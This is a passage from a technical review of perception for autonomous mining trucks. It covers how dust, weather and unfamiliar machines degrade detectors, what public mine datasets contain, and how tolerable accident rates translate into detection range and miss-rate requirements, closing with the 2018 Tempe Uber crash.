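The results differed on the study's second dataset, which Bosch recorded in eight German cities with five radars per car. A network trained in normal weather did at least as well in rain as one trained in rain, while training only in rain lowered the score in normal weather by about 7 points. One likely reason for the difference is how each system turns raw radar data into points. K-Radar keeps a fixed share of the strongest reflections, so noise may replace real echoes when they weaken. Bosch keeps only peaks that stand out from their surroundings. Bosch's data contain no snow, so they do not contradict the heavy-snow result. K-Radar's test set has only 14 recordings for seven kinds of weather, so any single row of the table is uncertain.

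### Dust that looks like a wall

Airborne dust is the most common visibility problem at a mine. In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) fitted open-source driving software to a large dump truck and found that the dust came from wind, tyres on dry soil, loading, dumping, engine exhaust and material spilling from the truck's bed. Much of it therefore rises where machines and people work close together.

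Lidar registers a dense dust cloud as a surface, and this false positive can stop a haul truck. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes tunnel tests in which a vehicle kept trying to avoid a wall of dust that stayed a constant distance ahead of it. Boss, the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge in 2007, also mistook dust for an object, according to *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* (Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues, 2022).

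A dust cloud can impair lidar even when it looks thin to a person. The mining review *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence* reports that lidar ranging begins to suffer once less than about 71–74% of the light gets through. *ShotcreteDepth* (Gregorek, Dethlefsen and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from a site where workers spray concrete onto surfaces. Dust clouds that showed up in the lidar data were mostly translucent to the camera, and at times the dust blinded the lidar partly or entirely. A second lidar, with a longer wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, returned no distances, though its internal processing may have been at fault. Pairs of camera images gave distances with an average error of about 0.3 metres, but the paper computed that error only where the lidar had usable points, so it leaves out the places where the dust was worst.

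One simple improvement is to set the lidar to report the last echo instead of the strongest. Otsuki and colleagues found that the strongest echo often came from nearby dust, while the last echo preserved more of the ground and the objects behind the dust. However, if a beam clips a thin cable and then hits a wall, a lidar set this way will report the wall and miss the cable.

### Filters that may remove a person

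Most dust filters exploit the weak echo from dust. The LIDROR filter, which Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues introduced in 2022, works as follows:

1. Mark every point with an intensity of 8 or less on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Count the neighbours of each marked point within a radius that grows with distance, since lidar points spread out further away.
3. Delete the marked point if it has too few neighbours.

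In one scene, 71% of dust points had an intensity of exactly 1, while nearly 88% of real points were above 8. The neighbour test was needed to distinguish the remaining 12% or so of real points from dust. A person in dark clothes at long range returns weak, sparse points, which can resemble dust in both intensity and density.

*Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications* (Cavieres, Cruz and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2025) compares LIDROR with a neural network that uses each point's position, intensity and movement since the previous scan. The researchers drove a small robot across a dry field with a quarry and raised dust with an air blower. Here recall is the share of dust points that a filter deletes, and precision is the share of deleted points that are dust.

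| Filter | Recall | Precision | Real points per 100 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDROR | 0.98 | 0.18 | 82 |
| Earlier convolutional network | 0.94 | 0.46 | 54 |
| New network | 0.97 | 0.70 | 30 |
| New network, trained at other sites | 0.98 | 0.58 | 42 |

All four filters remove nearly all the dust, but they differ in how much of the real scene they delete with it. The published accuracies imply that LIDROR deleted about a fifth of the real points and the new network deleted one or two per cent. The new network took about 0.07 seconds per scan, fast enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second. Its precision fell from 0.70 to 0.58 when its training data came from other places, so learned filters need local testing, like other learned components.

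Even one or two per cent could matter, depending on which points they are. A lidar with beams 0.17 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically puts about 17 points on a person 50 metres away. If the filter's mistakes are spread evenly over the scene, that person loses at most one point. If the mistakes cluster on dark, distant objects, the person may lose most of those points. Scores averaged over all points cannot distinguish these cases, and Cavieres and colleagues did not test people separately. *Robust Collision-free Lightweight Aerial Autonomy for Unknown Area Exploration* (2021) provides some evidence of clustering, reporting that on a drone flight in a West Virginia coal mine, deleting points by intensity also made the system miss thin and poorly reflecting obstacles.

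Otsuki and colleagues had a more encouraging result on their truck. A mannequin and traffic cones behind a dust cloud kept a high intensity, so an intensity filter would have kept them. The intensity of the ground behind the same cloud fell to the level of the dust. A person's echo would weaken in the same way in thicker dust or further away. Otsuki's team set a separate threshold for each lidar model, because intensity scales differ between sensors, and deleted dust only after the software had identified the ground. They did not report a miss rate for people.

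When a filter deletes a cloud of airborne particles from the lidar data, the space behind the cloud is still unobserved. A planner that treats this space as free could drive a 290-tonne load into it. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) distinguishes particles that the beam can pass through from particles that absorb it completely. Filtering helps only if some light reaches the object and returns to the sensor.

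Radar is the natural complement, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which dust and smoke had minimal effect on its signals. But that work is evidence only about the signal, and neither of their datasets contains dust, so they can't be used to test a learned detector in those conditions. Thermal cameras record heat from warm bodies and need no light, but none of the dust experiments above included one.

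### Dust after dark

In *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2022), Alves Ferreira Neto tested cameras in combined conditions on a track built to resemble an open-pit mine. He trained nine versions of a network to label each pixel as drivable ground, vehicle, person or background, using a dataset that included images taken in dust, in rain and at night. A pickup truck raised the dust by driving past the cameras.

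For the version with the best overall score, overlap with the correct labels was 87.1% by day, 84.8% in dust, 85.4% at night and 65.7% at night with dust. Night and dust together lowered the overlap by 21 points, while their separate effects add up to about 4. Across all nine versions, dust alone lowered the overlap by at most 3 points, night alone by at most 6, and the combination by 9 to 21.

The headlights are a plausible explanation. By day, sunlight falls on an object from above, and the reflected light crosses the dust once to reach the camera. At night, light from the vehicle crosses the dust twice, as a lidar pulse does, and the dust nearest the lamps reflects glare into the lens. Testing dust and darkness in separate sessions would miss this problem, which matters because many mines work through the night.

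### Artificial weather as a substitute for real weather

Real bad-weather data are scarce. *FogDrive* (2026) lists the main collections: Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 kilometres, the Canadian CADC dataset has 7,000 frames of snow, and ACDC has 4,006 images, of which only about 1,000 show fog. Developers therefore often add artificial fog or snow to clear images and reuse the existing labels. A common assumption is that a network that works in artificial fog or snow will also work in real fog or snow.

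Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested that assumption on networks trained on clear city scenes to label every pixel. They scored each network on 15 artificial effects of medium strength and on real ACDC images, then measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
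|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruption is a reliable stand-in overall, and the average supports them for a rough ranking of networks. The claim is much weaker for individual conditions. The artificial score accounts for 75% of the differences between networks in snow (the squared correlation), but only 12% in fog and 7% at night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness effect makes images lighter.

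Even a high correlation shows only that the networks rank in a similar order on artificial and real images. If every network loses 10 points in artificial snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation is perfect, but the artificial images greatly underestimate the loss. A safety case must include the size of the loss, so artificial images can help developers choose between networks but cannot supply the error rate for an ODD that includes fog.

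Simulated weather for lidar has similar gaps. Yang and Bos showed that snow simulations that leave out settled snow predicted the wrong trend for cars. Older fog simulations spread the fog evenly, so they cannot reproduce a dense patch that hides one car but not the one next to it. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues, 2021) presents a real-time dust simulation and compares it with measurements. Any such model needs this kind of check before its results count as evidence.

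### Failures that hit several sensors at once

Combining sensors helps because each can cover some of the others' weaknesses. But using all three eliminates a vehicle's weather problem only if at least one of them always works well.

The K-Radar dataset recorded camera, lidar and radar together in real weather, so it can be used to check whether they degrade at the same time. *DinoRADE* (2026) estimates that the weather partly blocks the camera in 7,500 of K-Radar's 35,000 frames, heavily blocks it in 4,800 and fully blocks it in 4,900, or about half of the dataset in total. *RAF* (2026), which describes a method for weighting the sensors by reliability, reports that in 9 of the 58 recordings snow, rain or fog covers the entire image and no object is visible. It adds that lidar and radar may be degraded in those recordings too. Heavy snow, in which the fair-weather radar detector scored zero,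 can therefore degrade the backup sensors at the same time as it blocks the camera.

Mud thrown up by a truck ahead can cover a camera and a lidar mounted side by side. Thick dust scatters both visible and laser light. Radar can penetrate it, but its resolution may be too coarse to separate a person from the machine next to them. Freezing slush can coat all three sensors. Because one cause can disable several sensors, a developer cannot multiply their separate miss rates to get the vehicle's overall miss rate.

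The sensors may also disagree. When radar shows an object in a dust cloud and the lidar and camera do not, the object could be a hidden vehicle or a ghost reflection. Braking every time brings back the needless stops that the dust filter was supposed to prevent, but waiting for a second sensor to confirm the object loses the benefit of radar, which can detect objects that dust hides from the other sensors.

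Some benchmarks cannot reveal these failures because they do not simulate the effects of weather on every sensor. In the widely used CARLA simulator, bad weather mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar stay close to ideal. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds realistic degradation to the lidar but not to the radar, on the grounds that no validated model of radar degradation exists and that radar is stable in fog and rain. This is reasonable for comparing fusion methods in those conditions, but the radar cannot fail in the test, so a good score does not show how a system would perform with slush covering its radar.

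Missing labels can instead make a detector look worse than it is. K-Radar's labels come partly from an automated process that uses lidar and camera data, and *DinoRADE* reports that some objects still have no label. *DinoRADE*'s detector found real objects that the benchmark counted as false positives. If the missing labels are concentrated where weather stopped the lidar and camera from detecting objects, the benchmark penalises radar for detecting what the other sensors miss, which is the reason for carrying it. A network trained on those labels would also learn to ignore those objects.

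## What mining machines must see, and why road-trained networks do not suffice

A haul truck meets fewer unknown objects than a car does, because the mine decides which machines enter the pit and tracks most of them by radio. Its perception system has to find whatever is missing from the map and the radio messages, including fallen rocks, gaps in a berm (the earth bank along the edge of a haul road) and people on foot beside house-sized machines. Road datasets contain very few such scenes.

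### Positions, maps and messages come first

An autonomous haulage system typically combines four sources of information:

1. Satellite positioning gives the truck's location. Otsuki and colleagues note that it generally works well under open sky, but on slopes and rough ground the software also needs the truck's height and tilt.
2. A surveyed map holds the haul roads as a series of waypoints. These routes stay the same for days or weeks, while loading and dumping areas change continuously. Leung, Hill and Melkumyan (2023), in *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining*, describe software that keeps up with moving roads by building maps from the GPS tracks of the mine's vehicles.
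3. Other machines report their positions by radio, and a control system uses the reports to keep vehicles apart.
4. Lidar, radar and cameras search for everything else.

The first three do not need a trained network. But none of them shows a person without a transmitter or a rock that fell a minute ago, so the truck depends on the fourth to stop for either.

Learned and rule-based functions can share that work in open-source software. On the dump truck of Otsuki and colleagues, rule-based filters first remove the ground and the dust, and an object detector then processes the remaining points. They adapted Autoware, open-source software for road vehicles that offers both learned and conventional detectors. A standard learned detector in Autoware recognises five classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians.

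Suppliers of retrofit kits, which convert existing trucks, give less detail. SafeAI, a Californian start-up, names sensor fusion and deep learning among its core technologies. *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* (Brosque and Halder), written by SafeAI's founder and a product manager, requires the perception system to identify equipment in the truck's path at 80 to 40 metres. Either a learned or a rule-based detector could meet this requirement. The ODD for their test site also bars people from the truck's path while it drives itself, so safety there depends on keeping people out as well as on detecting them. In July 2026 another supplier, EACON, put six converted Komatsu trucks to work without safety drivers, on day shifts at a gold mine in Western Australia. Its announcement, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations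 in Western Australia* (2026), credits the system with "360° perception" but does not specify the sensors or which functions are learned.

Komatsu's customers have run driverless trucks since 2008, about four years before deep networks became the leading method for recognising objects in images, so the original design probably relied on positioning, maps, radio messages and conventional obstacle detection. This history does not show how much of the current software is learned. The billions of tonnes those trucks have moved are evidence for the whole system, including its control over who enters, and cannot simply count as evidence for a neural network in a newer retrofit.

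### Machines of unfamiliar size

In *AutoMine*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) labelled people and machines at five strip mines in Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi, China. The table gives their average dimensions and the volume of a box around each.

| Object | Length × width × height (m) | Volume (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.89 × 0.75 × 1.81 | 1.2 |
| Car or other civilian vehicle | 4.78 × 1.90 × 1.77 | 16 |
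| Bulldozer | 8.31 × 4.45 × 3.37 | 125 |
| Wide-body truck | 9.53 × 3.55 × 4.06 | 137 |
| Excavator | 12.82 × 4.78 × 5.93 | 363 |
| Mining truck | 15.39 × 8.82 × 7.75 | 1,052 |

The difference between German and American cars was enough to make a lidar detector fail a standard test, and the differences here are much larger. The ordinary trucks in the same dataset average 220 cubic metres. If a network placed a box of that size inside a mining truck of 1,052 cubic metres, the overlap would be 220 / 1,052 = 0.21, but AutoMine requires 0.7. The box would also be 5 metres too narrow, and a planner that relied on it could steer into the part of the truck outside the box.

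At the other extreme, a person or a pickup is tiny beside a haul truck, which can weigh over 250 tonnes empty and carry another 360, according to Leung and colleagues. The truck's height and bulk create large blind areas. The AutoMine team fitted one lidar and two cameras to their SUV, but their mining truck carried a main lidar, three edge lidars, three blind-spot lidars, a solid-state laser sensor, three radars and two cameras.

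More sensors mean more alignment work. Otsuki and colleagues note that crews often have to take a large machine apart for transport and reposition its sensors when they reassemble it on site. They then have to check how the sensors are aligned with each other, though the fields of view may barely overlap and there may be no flat ground nearby. An alignment error of 1 degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, which can make a person at the edge of the truck's path appear to be outside it.

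### Ground that is hard to tell from an obstacle

On a paved road, kerbs and painted lines mark where a vehicle may drive. According to *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024), the retaining walls and drivable areas of an open-pit mine are made of the same material and have no distinct boundary. In a camera image, the road and the wall may therefore look like one continuous stretch of brown earth. Lidar can measure the wall's height, but not whether the road edge beside it will bear a loaded truck. Spilled ore looks much like the road it lies on. Potholes and trenches are even harder to detect because they do not rise above the surface.

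The same height difference can also require different responses. In an example from Otsuki and colleagues, a truck can drive through a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. The right response depends on the vehicle, its load and its motion, so engineers cannot store it permanently in the map.

Autoware's standard ground filter divides a lidar scan into sectors and classifies points by slope and height. Otsuki and colleagues found that with one set of thresholds the filter classified uneven ground as obstacles, which would stop the truck needlessly, while with another it classified small obstacles such as rocks as ground. The object detector receives only the points that the filter has not classified as ground, so it would miss those rocks no matter how accurate it was.

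In an off-road comparison, a newer filter, GSeg3D, separated a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation from the uneven ground, whereas the standard filter misclassified parts of them. The comparison was visual, without error rates, so it supports further development but cannot show how often GSeg3D would miss a rock or a person.

Rule-based obstacle detection has the advantage of not needing to identify objects. Anything that stands out from the ground can make the truck stop, including machines that appear in no training set. A learned detector could distinguish a rock from a rough patch of road, but only if developers have enough examples of both.

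### What public mine data contain

Such examples are scarce. AutoMine has about 18,000 labelled frames and 90,000 boxes in nine classes: pedestrians, civilian vehicles, bulldozers, excavators, mining trucks, wide-body trucks, other trucks, tractors and trailers. Li's team lists 12 million boxes for Waymo's public road dataset, more than 130 times as many. AutoMine's classes also leave out rocks and berms. Otsuki and colleagues still count it among the most relevant datasets, because most off-road data come from small robots or passenger-sized vehicles, which record the scene from a different height. *AutoMine* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that covers eight mines and five vehicles, but its benchmarks concern positioning and navigation.

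AutoMine's scoring also favours nearby objects, on the grounds that distant ones in a mine are neither important nor easy to detect. That conflicts with SafeAI's requirement to identify equipment from 80 metres. The main lidar on both AutoMine trucks has a range of only 70 metres, so a high score would be weak evidence that a network can detect objects at the distances where a heavy truck may need to start braking.

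*UnsOcc* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public scores. Its network divides the space ahead into cubes 0.3 metres wide and predicts whether each is empty or belongs to one of 11 classes. This suits mines because a rock pile does not fit neatly into a box. The data are 135 sequences, averaging 55 frames each, recorded at several Chinese open-pit mines by day and night and in rain, snow and dust.

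The table compares UnsOcc with CGFormer, an existing camera-only network. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct cubes of each class, and 100 is perfect.

| Class | Share of labelled space | Camera only | Camera and lidar (UnsOcc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable surface | 73.99% | 61.07 | 37.24 |
| Other terrain | 23.70% | 31.05 | 29.37 |
| Truck | 1.04% | 22.92 | 32.17 |
| Barrier | 0.34% | 10.92 | 8.89 |
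| Excavator | 0.14% | 8.06 | 13.63 |
| Car | 0.01% | 4.69 | 23.10 |
| Wide-body truck | 0.007% | 0.22 | 15.55 |
| Pedestrian | 0.007% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 11 classes | | 15.72 | 20.57 |

All eight networks in the comparison scored 0.00 for pedestrians. Rarity alone does not explain this, because wide-body trucks fill an equally small share of the space and UnsOcc scored 15.55 on them. Size may also matter, since a person fills about 45 cubes and a wide-body truck about 5,000. Wu and colleagues also removed moving objects from the lidar data before building the labels, which may have contributed. UnsOcc scored 21.6 for pedestrians on the nuScenes road data, with larger cubes, so it can learn to recognise people from suitable data.

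A score of zero means the result cannot be used as evidence that the network recognises workers. It does not prove that a truck would hit someone, because the network may have marked the person's cubes as occupied but given them the wrong class, and a truck could still stop for them. The published scores do not show whether the network did this or missed the person entirely.

The average also hides UnsOcc's weakness at finding drivable surface. UnsOcc has the highest average of the eight networks, but it is almost 24 points worse than the camera-only network at this task. A developer who chose by average score would therefore get a network that is more accurate on rare machines but less accurate on the ground the truck has to drive on.

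### From paved streets to a mock mine

Alves Ferreira Neto ran the clearest test of road-trained networks on mine-like ground. His Kamino dataset has 11,479 labelled images, which he recorded from a van on unpaved Brazilian roads and on the 3-kilometre mock-mine track where he also tested cameras in dust and darkness. He compared his own networks with ones trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of paved city streets. The scores measure overlap with the correct labels, and the average includes the background.

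| Network | Training data | Track or road | Car | Person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab with MobileNetV2 | city streets | 59.4% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 31.5% |
| PSPNet | city streets | 63.2% | 44.3% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| CMSNet-M2 | Kamino | 96.5% | 78.7% | 75.9% | 87.0% |

PSPNet was the best of the four road-trained networks. The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, because both networks use MobileNetV2 to extract features from the image. The road-trained version missed most cars and people, even though they look much the same on dirt as on asphalt, so accuracy drops on familiar objects as well as on unfamiliar terrain.

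The 29-point gap between PSPNet and the best local network probably overstates the benefit of local data. Alves Ferreira Neto extracted the images from video at one or five frames per second and drew the training images from all locations and conditions. The test images therefore probably show places that also appear in the local networks' training images, and this kind of overlap also inflated the scores of road planners.

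In other respects, the test was easier than a mine would be. The van's viewpoint is similar to a car's, and the labels include no excavators, rocks or berms. Kamino is good evidence that training on city data does not suffice on unpaved ground, but it does not show that 11,479 local images are enough for a haul truck.

### Underground

Satellite positioning does not work underground, but a machine can locate itself by comparing lidar scans or camera images with a record of the tunnel. *LookUP* (2019) did this with cameras in two mines, using images from earlier drives as the reference. The method becomes unreliable where stretches of tunnel look alike, because a scan or image may match several places equally well.

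*From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues, 2026) adds poor light, dust, and bends and roof supports that block the view. The simulated coal face was 5 metres wide and 3 metres high, with light of only 5 to 10 lux, about the level of a lit street at night. People and machines share this space, so the machines have little room to steer around anyone.

Data is also hard to collect because electronic equipment needs safety certification for use in an explosive atmosphere. Ranasinghe and colleagues therefore walked a handheld scanner along about 1 kilometre of roadway in an Australian coal mine, away from the active face, and obtained 16 scans. They scanned people, vehicles and conveyor parts separately and inserted them digitally, then added simulated scenes.

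A network trained only on the simulations had an overlap score of about 0.21 on real scans, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the training data included real scans, the score was 0.79. Simulation was clearly a poor substitute for scans of the real tunnel. The higher score is still weak evidence, because the test set held only ten scans, simulated and real together. Probably two or three were real, and those came from the same roadway as the training scans. The system also monitors the mine from fixed or portable units and has not had to detect people from a moving machine.

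Other groups have put perception on underground vehicles. In *Autonomous Docking Using Learning-Based Scene Segmentation in Underground Mine Environments*, Rajvanshi, Krasner and colleagues (2022) used a learned network to label the scene so that a coal shuttle car could dock with a cutting machine. Other modules turned the labels into a map of free space, a path and driving commands. Mining Magazine's *Sandvik Automine concept unveiled* reports that a driverless loader at Sandvik's test mine stopped for an "unexpected" pedestrian during a demonstration, but a single staged stop is not enough to estimate how often the system would miss a person.

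### Trained at one mine, tested at another

Apparently no one has published a test in which a mining vehicle's obstacle detector was trained on data from one mine and evaluated at another. Li's team split AutoMine's frames 70 to 30 between training and testing, and Wu and colleagues split theirs by sequence, but neither team states that it kept any mine out of training. Wu and colleagues also deployed their network on vehicles at several mines and report that its advantages held, but they don't give scores for each site.

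*Towards Spatial Perception for Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Subterranean Mining Environments* (2026) describes a robot that searched for minerals at two underground sites, one of them an active magnesite mine. The researchers changed only the text description of the target and did not retrain the network. The result is encouraging for networks that accept text descriptions, but missing a mineral deposit injures nobody, so the tolerable error rate is much higher than for safety-critical perception.

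*Automated rock joint trace mapping using a supervised learning model* (2026), by contrast, reports that a network that traces cracks in rock faces scored poorly across sites. The paper attributes this to differences in surface texture, lighting and how annotators had drawn the cracks, and recommends limited retraining at each site before use. Surfaces and lighting would also differ between sites for a haul truck's cameras. The dust filter of Cavieres and colleagues, which also did worse when trained elsewhere, is a closer comparison.

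AutoMine's recordings could support a first test of how much accuracy a detector loses at an unfamiliar mine. If researchers can trace each recording to its mine, they could train a detector on four mines, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every mine had served as the test site. Comparing the results with those from a split that mixes recordings from different mines would give an estimate of the loss. All five mines are in northern China, so an operator in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron-ore region, would still need local data.

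## Turning a tolerable accident rate into requirements on the detector

A developer who has measured a detector's miss rate still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. One way to decide is to start from the accident rate that people will accept and work back to what the detector must find, how far away, how quickly and how reliably.

### From accidents to misses

The derivation starts with the hazard that the vehicle hits something because its perception system failed to report it in time. Somebody then has to choose how often that may happen. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists principles for making this choice that are used with ISO 21448, the international standard for functional insufficiencies in road vehicles. One is that the new system must be at least as safe overall as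 the one it replaces. Another is that its developer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Developers then divide the overall target into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

The tolerable risk from perception depends heavily on judgement. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts it at between 1/20 and 1/1,000 of the total accident risk, depending on how much of the risk comes from perception and how much safer than human drivers the vehicle should be.

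Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked through the whole derivation for a car following another vehicle on a German motorway:

1. In 2019, 19,980 accidents on German motorways caused severe or fatal injuries, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one per 130,000 hours.
2. A target roughly ten times better is one such collision per million hours.
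3. A miss matters only in some situations, such as when the vehicle ahead is braking or is less than 5 seconds from a collision. In 150 hours of drone recordings, cars were in such situations 30.8% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h. Weighted by the time spent at each speed, the share is 0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199.
4. The tolerable rate of severe misses is therefore 0.000001 / 0.199, or about 0.000005 per hour. That is one in 200,000 hours.

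Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, from missed detections to a collision rate. They tested PointPillars, a research lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. At that rate of 12.1 missed frames per hour, their calculation gives a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. The figure is deliberately pessimistic because they assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the maximum permitted speed.

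The result also depends on counting frames; if the three misses are counted as three events instead, the predicted interval rises to 2.3 hours. Oboril's team acknowledges that its method gives one miss of 500 frames the same score as 100 misses of five frames each, although their effects on the road would be very different.

The model also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. If all the severe misses happened during the dangerous fifth of driving time, collisions would be five times as frequent as the model predicts. Heavy spray could cause some of this overlap, since it hides the vehicle ahead and makes sudden braking more likely.

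For rarer situations, such as a person walking in front of a haul truck, a probability per encounter is more useful:

tolerable miss probability = tolerable collision rate / (encounters per hour × share that depend on the detector)

Suppose a mine tolerates one collision between a truck and a person on foot per 10 million truck-hours, and someone on foot enters a truck's path once per 10,000 truck-hours. If the person steps clear or a radio tag stops the truck in nine cases out of ten, the detector must prevent the collision in the tenth. It can miss at most 0.0000001 / (0.0001 × 0.1) = 1% of the people in those remaining cases. If access control weakens and encounters become ten times as common, the limit for the same detector falls to 0.1%.

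False positives need a limit too. Oboril and colleagues found that on the motorway at 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe rear-end collision only if the vehicle behind was following at less than 20 metres. They therefore concentrated on missed detections, but a developer would have to repeat this check for other traffic conditions.

### Range and delay

A miss rate is usable as a requirement only if it specifies the point by which the system must have reported the object. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) recommend stating a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. The safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians, uses requirements of this kind.

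The minimum range is the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the object coming into view and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration. The table gives the results for two illustrative machines.

| | Car | Loaded haul truck |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Delay | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Deceleration | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
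| Distance travelled during the delay | 6.7 m | 13.9 m |
| Braking distance | 15.0 m | 48.3 m |
| Required range | 22 m | 62 m |

The truck needs almost three times the car's range at nearly the same speed, mostly because it brakes more weakly. On a ramp descending at 10%, gravity would reduce its deceleration by about 1 m/s², and the required range would rise to about 110 metres, well beyond the 70-metre range of the main lidar on AutoMine's truck. If another truck is approaching at the same speed on level ground, both need room to stop, so they must detect each other at 124 metres.

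The same formula gives a limit on delay. If the lidar first detects a person at 70 metres, the truck on level ground has 70 − 48.3 = 21.7 metres, or 1.56 seconds, before the brakes must take effect.

*The missing link* (2021), which describes a safety case for perception components, separates hazardous errors from benign ones and gives misses within 20 metres as an example of hazardous errors. That limit would be nearly right for the car in the table, but it would exclude most of the misses that could make the haul truck hit someone.

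### Misses that come in runs

A per-frame miss rate does not measure how long each miss lasts. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames, and the truck will stop too late if the detector misses her in five frames in a row. At ten frames per second, the truck travels about 7 metres during those five frames.

If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If the misses share a cause, such as dark clothing or a dust cloud, the probability can be as high as 0.1, which is 10,000 times greater for the same per-frame miss rate.

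A small share of difficult encounters can account for most of the probability of consecutive misses. Suppose dust surrounds the person in 5% of encounters and the detector then misses her in 90% of frames, while in clear air it misses her in 5.8%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of five misses in a row is about 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or 3%, nearly 3,000 times the estimate that assumes misses are independent.

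Detection errors can last for many consecutive frames in real data. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) reports that a detector combining camera and lidar failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. A tracker can bridge a gap of one or two frames, but not one that long. The paper also reports a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds.

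Developers should therefore count encounters rather than frames. For the haul truck, they should measure the share of people whom the system has not yet reported when the truck is 62 metres away, separately for each kind of weather and light.

### Why sensor failure rates do not simply multiply

The same reasoning applies to redundant sensors. If a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss 1% of people, multiplying the rates suggests that all three miss the same person only once in a million encounters. The correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

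P(all miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses | camera misses) × P(radar misses | both miss)

Suppose that freezing slush covers all three sensors in 0.1% of encounters, and that this accounts for a tenth of each sensor's misses. The probability that all three miss is then at least 0.1%. Improving the sensors' clear-weather performance or adding a fourth sensor that the same slush can cover would barely change that probability.

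Multiplying the miss rates of individual sensors can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the developer has to show that the sensors fail independently, which requires recordings from all of them at once. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in a million directly takes a very large amount of driving, whereas a modest test can show that a single sensor misses about one person in a hundred. If three such sensors failed independently, all three would miss the same person about one time in a million.

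For example, if the camera and the lidar each miss a person in 100 of 10,000 recorded encounters, and their misses are independent, both should miss the person in about one encounter. If both miss the person in 30 encounters, the lidar misses 30% of the people the camera misses, and the combined miss rate is 0.3% instead of 0.01%.

Sensors can also share causes of failure that have nothing to do with weather. Networks trained on the same recordings may all miss a rare object that those recordings lack. The sensors also usually feed the same tracking and planning software, which can mishandle an object that every sensor has detected.

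### The Tempe crash of 2018

Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had radar, lidar and cameras, and its automated driving system reported no sensor failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
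|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
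| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it had no record that she was steadily crossing the road. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

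The car had enough distance to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, and with a half-second delay, the car needed about 52 metres to stop.

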